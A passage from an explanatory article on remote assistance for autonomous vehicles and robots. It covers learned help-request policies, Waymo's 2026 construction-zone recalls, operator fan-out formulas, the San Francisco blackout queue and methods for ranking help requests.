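The software was trained entirely offline, so it learned from recordings without trying out its decisions as it went. The recordings came from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings. The researchers added artificial interventions, modelled on the behaviour of 27 people from an earlier study, and obtained more than 99,000 training sequences. Offline training avoids interrupting real operators with questions from untrained software. However, a recording shows only what happened after the choice someone made, so the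 software can overrate choices that are rare in the data. To counter this, the researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such choices.

They first compared the finished policy with simpler ones in simulation, on new maps and with simulated users who always responded at once. With interventions modelled on experts, the robot explored 232 square metres, against 199 with the fixed rules. With interventions modelled on novices, it explored 217, against 190. One of the simpler policies used the same two predictions, asking for help whenever expected progress was below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with it. The robot then explored 219 square metres with the expert interventions and 205 with the novice ones, more than half of the finished policy's improvement over the fixed rules in both cases. A designer who can't implement the full method could therefore get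 much of its benefit from two predictions and a cut-off for each.

The simulation also let the researchers replay the same moment with and without a person's help, which is almost impossible in the field. They did this for 40 moments from the missions. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is good evidence that the help caused the extra progress, at least in the simulator.

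Twenty people then supervised a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, outdoors. The robot explored by itself while its supervisor watched a map and could place waypoints to guide it. The supervisor also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, and so could not watch the map all the time. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from the fixed rules and one with alerts from the learned policy.

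| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | n/a | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | n/a | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rules and sent 37% fewer alerts. An alert counted as a success if the person intervened and the robot made measurable progress before the next alert. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rules, and seven and four under the learned policy, which suggests that most of the reduction was in unsuccessful alerts.

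Participants rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire, and it was significantly lower with the learned policy than in either of the other conditions. The differences in recovery time and trust could be due to chance, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules may have kept people's trust because they respond to things a person can see, such as a robot standing still. If so, a policy's requests for help can improve without its users noticing.

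The study had few participants, mostly novices from research and university circles, and used one robot on one task. The outdoor trial left out the simple policy with two cut-offs, so it can't show whether the more elaborate training was necessary on a real robot. The study's records did not allow a comparison of different types of failure.

For cars, what the software is trained to predict matters more than any of these limits. The robots' software learned to predict explored area. At worst, a robot usually got stuck or wasted time, so the designers never had to train the software to recognize that some progress is harmful. Software trained in the same way to predict how far a car would travel would give a high score to a clear, empty lane even if road workers had closed it.

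### The car that does not ask

An error is silent when the vehicle gives no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose a car classifies a closed lane as open and estimates a 0.1% chance that it is wrong. If it asks for help only when that estimate exceeds 3%, it won't ask about this lane, and lowering the threshold to 1% wouldn't change that. A threshold below 0.1% would make it ask about the lane, but probably also about most of its ordinary decisions, because its estimates for those are similar. If operators are wrong 2% of the time and the car follows their answers, the extra questions would cause more errors than they prevent.

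Lowering the threshold for asking for help catches errors that a car makes with moderate confidence, which may be common, but it can't make up for a model that has missed the relevant fact altogether.

Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 test this argument. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 times that its cars entered construction zones. Six were in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

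The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that these incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents in May.

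Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The regulator's report on the first recall does not mention a request for help from any of the 13 cars, and neither do the press accounts of the November incidents. The report mentions remote assistance only as part of the remedy, where Waymo lists changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. This suggests that operators had been able to do little for a car already inside one. It is unclear whether any car asked for help before entering, or whether anyone answered.

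The Phoenix case best fits the idea of a silent failure because, according to NHTSA's report, the cars did not recognise the closure signs they passed. A car that does not register a sign cannot calculate how uncertain its reading of that sign is. Unless something else in the scene raised the car's estimate of error, no practical threshold would have triggered a request for help.

The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's report, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that failed to recognise the zone resembles the cars in Phoenix. A car that recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else perceived the closure correctly but weighed the hazards wrongly, so an operator's confirmation that the lane was closed would have added no information.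 That car needed help deciding whether to drive between the cones, and it would have requested that help only if its software treated crossing a line of cones as doubtful.

One passenger's account also casts doubt on the assumption that the software in these cars was confident. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near the merge. But a passenger can't see the software's probabilities, and jerky driving can also result from several confident plans in quick succession. If the software was uncertain, a lower threshold might have helped, provided that the car asked early enough. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so asking at the first cone is probably too late.

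The Waymo car that tried to pass the highway patrol may well have detected every patrol vehicle but missed what they were doing together. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being "plenty confused" by a first traffic break but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. A human driver can notice that a scene is strange without understanding it, but a car needs a separate measure of strangeness to do the same, such as disagreement between models or a detector trained on ordinary driving.

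### Catching silent failures from outside

Part of Waymo's first remedy made a car slow down when it "detects that it may be in a construction zone." This works like a lower threshold for caution, and it helps only if the car has some evidence of a closure. Another part improved the company's information about planned closures, which can reach a car whose cameras have missed the signs. This better addresses what happened in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, but it can't help when a road crew closes a lane without notice.

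*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The repeated failures suggest that Waymo was correcting the kinds of closure it knew about while others remained. The updates may still have helped, but Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly before and after them.

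A designer can also make the car ask before certain actions, however confident it is. For example, it could ask before crossing any line of cones or overtaking a police vehicle with its lights on. Such a rule would have made a car ask for help if it had recognised the cones but given them too little weight. The rule would also produce many unnecessary questions, so it makes sense only for rare manoeuvres with grave consequences. The car must still detect the cones or the police vehicle, though it doesn't have to understand what they mean.

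The hardest part is finding out how often a car fails without asking for help. Answers to past requests can't reveal this, because they cover only the decisions a car asked about. If engineers use those answers to recalibrate the software, they may improve its estimates in doubtful scenes without correcting its confident mistakes.

Reviewing a sample of the decisions that cars made alone fills part of the gap. If people check 10,000 of these decisions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by a standard 95% bound. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million such decisions a day could still make up to 300 errors daily. Waymo's failures were so rare (11 reported incidents in 40 days across a fleet of thousands) that a random sample would probably miss them. Reviewing every drive past a known lane closure would find them much sooner. Reviewers would have to use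 roadwork notices and police records to find those drives, because searching the cars' logs for cones would miss the cars that failed to see them.

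## How many vehicles one person can serve

So far, each decision has involved one vehicle and an operator free to answer. Remote help saves labour only if each operator serves several vehicles, so a company needs to know the fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can manage effectively.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. For a robotaxi that asks for help, NT is roughly the time between requests, and IT is the time the operator spends on each request.

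Suppose a survey boat works for 10 minutes before it needs a person, who then spends 30 seconds on it. While the boat works unattended, the operator can help 20 other boats for 30 seconds each. Adding the first boat gives 21:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 600/30 + 1 = 21

With 21 boats, the operator is always busy, because 21 interactions of 30 seconds fill the whole 10.5-minute cycle. This works only if the boats need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no free time to catch up. The formula therefore gives an upper limit. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise that limit to 41 boats, so a clearer screen can help as much as better navigation software.

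Neglect time also depends on the level of performance the operator will accept. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, had people guide simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots directed one junction at a time had almost stopped. An operator who wanted 60% would have to return to a waypoint robot sooner than one who accepted 40%, and so could manage fewer robots.

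For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one of the boats could run unattended for only two minutes, the operator could attend to only four others before returning to it. The check is stricter than necessary, since the operator could return to the difficult boat several times before the rest needed attention. This way, one person could manage the difficult boat and 16 ordinary ones, still four fewer boats than in a fleet without it.

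### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) combines the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with another vehicle and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If each boat waits 30 seconds on average, fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can serve, falls from 21 to 11, and if each waits 90 seconds, it falls to 6.

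The operator loses working time when a boat waits because its problem was overlooked, but not when it waits in a queue, since the operator is then already busy with another boat. Including the queue in the formula therefore makes an allowance for idle boats rather than measuring how much work one person can do, and the right allowance changes with the number of boats. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not as a prediction.

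They tested the idea with 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the operator had to replan when something unexpected happened, which was 7 or 13 times in a 30-minute session. Waiting caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue, although both figures varied widely.

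Including waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which planning software the operator used. Cuts of that size would reduce the 21 boats to between 7 and 13. The smallest cut came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

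Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. A vehicle that asks for help should remove much of that delay, because the operator no longer has to spot the problem. The delay remains when a vehicle fails without alerting the operator, and someone responsible for 40 vehicles is less likely to notice such a failure than someone responsible for four.

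### Measuring fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed neglect time and fan-out as ways to judge how much attention a robot demands. Neglect time proved difficult to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried placing a simulated robot at a random point in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently longer than users left robots alone in practice. Users redirected robots before they reached an obvious dead end, and often set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots with distant ones.

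Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is

fan-out = AT/IT

If a robot keeps working while the operator interacts with it, its activity time (AT) equals its neglect time (NT) plus its interaction time (IT), so the number of robots one operator can handle, AT/IT, equals NT/IT + 1. If the robot stands still during the interaction, AT equals NT, and the operator can handle one fewer robot.

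To measure fan-out directly, researchers gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Groups of eight people raced to find 10 targets, with cash prizes for the fastest because paid volunteers in earlier sessions had not always tried. The robots differed only in how they dealt with obstacles.

| Average number of active robots | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
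|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Robot bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Robot plans a way round obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Better software more than tripled fan-out. With the best robots, removing some obstacles raised it from about five to nine, and a screen that forced people to scroll lowered it to four. A ratio measured on quiet suburban roads could therefore be far too high for a city centre, even with the same cars and operators.

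The races also tested the formula. Because every robot had the same controls, dividing activity time by fan-out should have given about the same interaction time for all three types, and it did in the first two conditions. With the low-resolution screen, however, the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. Olsen and Wood concluded that the formula becomes less reliable when a person can barely keep one robot moving.

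Crandall and colleagues wanted to predict a team's performance from tests with individual robots. They had people neglect a robot for set periods while doing arithmetic or guiding a second robot, then measured how far the neglected robot's performance fell and how quickly it recovered once it got attention again. One version used a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. They then used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three robots.

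The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked robots in different areas and ignored each one until a target appeared nearby. The formula assumes that every vehicle needs regular attention, but in some work an operator can leave a few vehicles idle. A robotaxi company can do this only with cars that have no passengers.

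*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the usual error in fan-out estimates to the operator's judgement. It argues that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between these two times grows. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out.

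Misjudging how long the boats can run unattended does harm in either direction. If they can run for 10 minutes but the operator returns to each after five, the operator has time for only 11 boats. If the operator returns after 20 minutes, he or she can serve 41, but each boat sits idle for the last 10 minutes. On average, only about 20 of the 41 are working unattended, so the larger fleet achieves almost nothing extra.

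*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, a 2025 follow-up, again found the new model more accurate, this time in a different test setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the model to commands that direct a group of robots at once. These commands let one person manage more robots, but make it harder for that person to see and direct each one.

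With help requests, each boat estimates when it needs attention, so an operator who trusts the requests no longer has to guess when to check it. But a poorly calibrated boat can make the same two mistakes an operator can, by requesting help when it doesn't need it or failing to request help when it does.

### Why a high fan-out can be a bad sign

Fan-out measures how many vehicles one operator can handle, but it does not determine when a vehicle should ask for help. A vehicle that never asked would have an unlimited calculated neglect time, so one operator could nominally serve any number of such vehicles, however many mistakes they made.

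The earlier delivery robot asks 40 times a day with an asking threshold of 3% and 15 times with a threshold of 7%. If it works for 10 hours and each answer takes a minute, raising the threshold increases fan-out from 15 robots to 40. If the robot's average chance of error on the 25 decisions it now makes alone is 5%, compared with 2% for the operator, it makes 0.75 more errors a day. At $1,000 per error, these cost $750, while asking 25 fewer questions at $10 each saves $250. The higher fan-out therefore leaves the company $500 a day worse off for each robot.

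If a question costs $50, the saving is $1,250 and the higher threshold is right. Fan-out affects this cost. An operator with few vehicles can often answer without delaying another vehicle, which lowers the cost of a question and justifies asking at a lower chance of error. The threshold and the staffing therefore have to be chosen together.

There is also a case for giving operators fewer vehicles than they could handle. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. When bombs were the only targets, people in pairs controlled an average of 2.2 robots each, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. Whetten and colleagues argue that performance didn't suffer, because the difference in bombs found per person was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, since pairs found an average of 3.6 bombs per person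 and solo operators found 5, and only eight people worked alone in that condition. With six robots and five buildings, a second person may have had little to do.

Their computer simulation is a better argument for leaving operators some free time. Each robot's performance rises while a person attends to it and falls while nobody does. An operator at full capacity reaches each robot only when its performance has dropped to the minimum, but an operator with free time can return earlier. Total performance peaked when operators had half their capacity free. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, and unlike the simulated robots, a car that is already driving well gains nothing from an operator's attention. In a fleet whose vehicles request help, the main benefit of free time is a shorter wait when several ask at once.

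Zoox manages this margin by monitoring how busy its operators are and, when necessary, bringing in more of them, transferring work to another centre or making fewer robotaxis available. Running fewer cars means giving fewer rides, but it keeps the remaining cars from needing the same operators at once.

### What the ratios in service count

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet included cars that were charging, being cleaned or parked, so there were fewer cars in service per agent. The 70 agents also included the team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

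The ratio would be lower if it counted only moving cars. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week. Assuming they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Counting off-duty employees would also lower the ratio. Aurora staffs its remote assistance desks around the clock in 12-hour shifts, and each person works three or four shifts a week. On that schedule, keeping 70 people on duty would require about 280 employees, so the whole fleet would have 11 cars per employee.

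Reports about Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in 2024, caused similar confusion in November 2023. The New York Times reported that it had 1.5 workers for every vehicle, while Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistance agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. These figures could both be true, because the first covered a much wider operations staff. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At the ratio Cruise gave, its agents would have spent between 30% and 80% of their time assisting cars.

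In Seoul, the delivery company Baemin has gone from two or three robots per operator to more than 20. If interaction time stayed the same, the formula implies that neglect time grew at least tenfold. But a company can also raise its ratio without improving the robots' software, by having operators only answer requests instead of watching every robot.

The law may determine how many drones one person flies. Under Part 107, the US rule for small drones that took effect in 2016, a remote pilot can fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. That limit would apply even to a drone that needed help only once a week, so a low ratio of drones to pilots is poor evidence that drones request help often.

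### What seven companies would not tell Senator Markey

How often vehicles ask for help would be more informative than any of these ratios, but the companies refused to disclose it. That refusal was the first finding in the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on 31 March 2026. Markey then called for federal safety officials to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

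The companies did not disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla did not address the question in its letter. May Mobility objected that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing.

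May Mobility has a point, since one company might count every request sent and another only those a person answered. A regulator could address this by setting a common definition. Waymo's objection is stronger, because city-level rates would help competitors, but a single national figure published some months late would reveal much less.

### A ceiling on Waymo's requests

Waymo's published totals still limit how much help its cars could have received in February 2026. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, the company had about 42.3 million seconds of agent time a week. Dividing this by four million miles gives

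42.3 million seconds / 4 million miles ≈ 10.6 seconds per mile

Waymo's agents had enough time to answer one 30-second request every 2.8 miles, or one 10-second request every 0.9 miles. Waymo's cars provided about 400,000 rides a week, so the agents had at most 106 seconds for each ride, and that time also had to cover any miles the car drove empty.

The real figure must be lower than this, because the calculation assumes that every agent answers driving requests without pause. If the agents spent half their time on such requests, they could answer one 30-second request every 5.7 miles.

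The ceiling applies to the agents' time, not to the number of requests the cars send, and the cars resolve most requests themselves. If four out of five requests used no agent time, the cars could send one every 0.6 miles without exceeding the ceiling. The totals therefore don't show whether a fleet rarely asks for help or asks constantly and withdraws most of its requests.

These figures do rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars. If Waymo's cars travelled at 15 mph, agents could have attended to each one for at most 4.4% of its driving time. Cruise reported that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. At 4%, Waymo's agents would have been busy for about 90% of their shifts. Unless they had almost no free time, Waymo's cars used help less than 4% of the time.

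The calculation applies only to February. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that by September Waymo was providing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. With the same 70 agents, the ratio would have risen from 43 cars per agent to 64, but the company may have hired more agents. Outsiders would need to know how many requests agents answer per mile and how long each one takes on average to replace the ceiling with an estimate. Waymo already measures its agents' handling time for their performance reviews.

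## When many vehicles ask at once

Ratios such as Waymo's 43 cars per agent describe an average week. They work as long as requests have unrelated causes, such as confusing cones for one car and a blocked street for another, because those requests are spread out over time. Correlated requests share a cause, such as a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update, and come from many vehicles at once. A company with plenty of operators for an average hour can have far too few when this happens.

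### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The utility PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic signals went dark across a large part of the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked an operator for a confirmation check first. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages.

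Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that asked for confirmation waited until an agent dealt with its request. For the first few hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because the power had also failed at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and directed its cars to park or return to their depots.

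Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for every long stop.

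Despite that success rate, stopped cars still delayed emergency crews. SFCTA's account of a hearing held by the city's supervisors in March 2026 describes an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended rides, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company that a car was blocking a fire truck. He sent five such messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, so the suspension did not clear the streets at once. The surge that left cars blocking roads also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline first responders used to report them, the company told the supervisors.

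The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems, and that an earthquake could have left thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Waymo's timeline partly supports him, since the company took 55 minutes to suspend rides after requests surged. It had less reason to stop in the four hours before the surge, when the cars were coping.

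*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by Bryant Walker Smith, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested three possible explanations: the cars may have lost their wireless links, they may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the third explanation best, though too few agents would also produce a backlog. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free the car in front before helping the one behind, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

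Smith also argued that Level 3 may be a better classification than Level 4 for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. Waymo later confirmed in a filing that its cars had waited at the intersections. Waiting was a poor fallback because the cars blocked traffic whenever an answer was slow to arrive.

### How a shared cause fills the queue

A hypothetical fleet has 900 cars and ten operators. Each operator takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour, or 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours, so the operators receive 450 requests an hour and are busy 37.5% of the time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once every 18 days.

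Then the power fails, and each moving car starts asking four times an hour. If all 900 kept moving, they would send 3,600 requests an hour, three times as many as the operators can answer. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows only until the moving cars send as many requests as the operators can handle:

moving cars = 1,200 / 4 = 300

The other 600 cars wait in a queue. The operators answer 1,200 requests an hour, so a car that joins the back waits half an hour. The queue reaches about 380 cars after 15 minutes and 520 after 30. Once the power returns and the cars go back to asking every two hours, the operators still need about 40 minutes to clear the queue.

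The queue starts to grow without recovering at about 1.33 requests per car per hour, but a manager who watched only waiting times could miss how close the fleet was to that point. If each car asked 1.2 times an hour, the operators would be busy 90% of the time, but the average wait would still be only about 20 seconds.

Withdrawn requests can also hide the danger of many vehicles asking at once. Waymo has reported that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, which saves agents' time when traffic conditions change quickly. For example, a delivery van blocking the lane may drive away, and the car can then withdraw its request. But a traffic signal that has lost power stays dark while the car waits, so waiting gives the car very little new information.

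Suppose the cars in the invented fleet normally send 2.5 requests an hour each and withdraw four out of five before an operator sees them. The operators answer the remaining 450 an hour, as before. If the cars can no longer withdraw requests, the operators face up to 2,250 an hour, nearly twice their capacity, even though no car is asking more often than usual. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars withdrew during the blackout, so how much this contributed is unclear. A company that plans its staffing around answered requests should still check what would happen if withdrawals stopped.

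A long queue also changes which questions are worth asking. In the earlier example of a $1,000 error, a $10 question and operators who are wrong 2% of the time, the asking threshold was 3%. If each minute a car stands in an intersection costs $2, a half-hour wait adds $60 to the cost of asking and raises the threshold to 9%. A car with a 5% chance of error should ask on a normal day, because asking costs $30 on average and acting alone costs $50. During the blackout, asking costs $90, so the same car should cross by itself.

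A 9% threshold is still too low because it leaves out the delay to other cars. With ten operators working, each answer uses three seconds of the team's capacity. If another 1,000 cars join the queue before it clears, one extra request makes each wait three seconds longer, for a total of 50 minutes, or $100. Including that cost raises the threshold to 19%. A fleet that keeps the 3% threshold it chose for short waits will keep asking questions that are no longer worth their cost.

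### Choosing which question to answer

A company that can't answer every vehicle's request promptly has to decide which to answer first. Answering them in the order they arrive is simple, but a car blocking an ambulance may then have to wait behind hundreds that aren't in anyone's way.

The search-or-ask model of Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, also covers several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. A central controller is designed to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

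No score based only on an agent's own urgency and chance of finding the answer will always give the best order for the person to answer requests. In the earlier example of tasks A, B and C, the best order for A and B changed once C arrived. With only A and B waiting, the expected cost is 6.10 if the person answers A first and 6.14 if they answer B first. With C also waiting, it is 7.65 if they answer A first and 7.36 if they answer B first.

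Calculating the best plan for all the tasks together soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it by solving smaller problems exactly. It works out the expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, and the expected cost of each pair if the two tasks shared one. The difference is the price of sharing:

price of sharing = cost of the pair − cost of the first alone − cost of the second alone

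Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. One loses 4 for every period of delay and the other loses 1. The person should answer the agent that loses 4 first. This makes the other wait two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a loss of 2. The policy adds the extra losses for all pairs of agents to the losses from the separate tasks. It then chooses the action with the lowest estimated total and repeats the calculation in the next period.

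Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the true optimum. The policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. For agents that weighed searching against asking but ignored one another, the cost was 1.24% above the optimum on average and 21% at worst. For agents that always asked, it was 31% above. With so few tasks, most of the saving over always asking therefore came from each agent weighing its own options. Coordination mattered more in larger groups. Compared with agents that ignored one another, it reduced the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, partly because agents searched more and asked less.

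Language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchasing manager gave similar results. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% on average compared with agents that ignored one another, although the saving varied greatly between the ten groups of tasks. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available. The policy also depends on good estimates of when the person will be free. In one simulated test where the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy did slightly worse than the uncoordinated agents.

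More seriously for a blackout, the model assumes that what one agent finds has no bearing on what another needs, but hundreds of cars at dark traffic signals need almost the same information. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of tasks. Each decision took 44 milliseconds with 48 tasks, but at that rate of growth a decision would take minutes with 600 cars in the queue, and in the hypothetical fleet an operator becomes free every three seconds.

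A long queue of similar requests may not need such a calculation. Wang and colleagues show that when no search can succeed and no agent has other work, the person should first answer the question where delay would do the most harm. Cars waiting at dark signals come close to this case. An operator centre could put cars blocking emergency vehicles first, then cars blocking traffic, then cars parked at the kerb. To deal with Smith's problem of robotaxis blocking one another, it would also have to count, for the car in front, the harm done by every car stuck behind it.

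Other researchers accept scoring each robot separately because it is faster. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the fleet as a restless bandit, a standard problem in which someone can attend to only a few of many processes while the others keep changing. Each robot gets a Whittle index, which is roughly the charge for an operator's time at which helping the robot now would be just as good as leaving it alone. Operators help the robots with the highest indices. This method accounts for what may happen to a robot later, and it performed better than one that considered only the immediate benefit. A company can also add a robot without solving the whole fleet's problem again.

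The restless-bandit method suits robots with different problems, such as one stuck against a wall and another about to enter rough ground. But it takes the fleet's need for help as given, while Wang's agents can reduce that need by searching. Wang and colleagues accept that such scores can still be useful approximations.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider robots that learn from the help they receive. Each answer gets one robot moving and also improves the software that all of them share. Their best method gives priority to robots that have failed and need a reset, followed by those most uncertain about what to do and those at risk of failing. Early in training, though, it leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching the others.

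With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The supervisors were also software and could switch between robots instantly. In a trial with two human supervisors and four robot arms, the advantage was small. The method is also less useful in a blackout than these figures suggest. If every car is uncertain for the same reason, ranking them by uncertainty hardly distinguishes them, and the software learns little from the hundredth answer about a dark signal that it didn't learn from the first ten.

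The retrieval crews in San Francisco had to travel to each car, so none of these methods would have suited them. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studied a supervisor who walks through a farm to free stuck robots. Each rescue changes how far the supervisor is from the other robots, so always going to the most valuable robot next can waste a lot of walking. The paper's method plans a whole route, weighs the travel against the value of each rescue, and updates the plan as the robots move. In simulation, it finished the work sooner and with less human effort than simpler rules did. A remote operator can switch between cars without travelling, so a company needs different rules for its operators and its retrieval crews.

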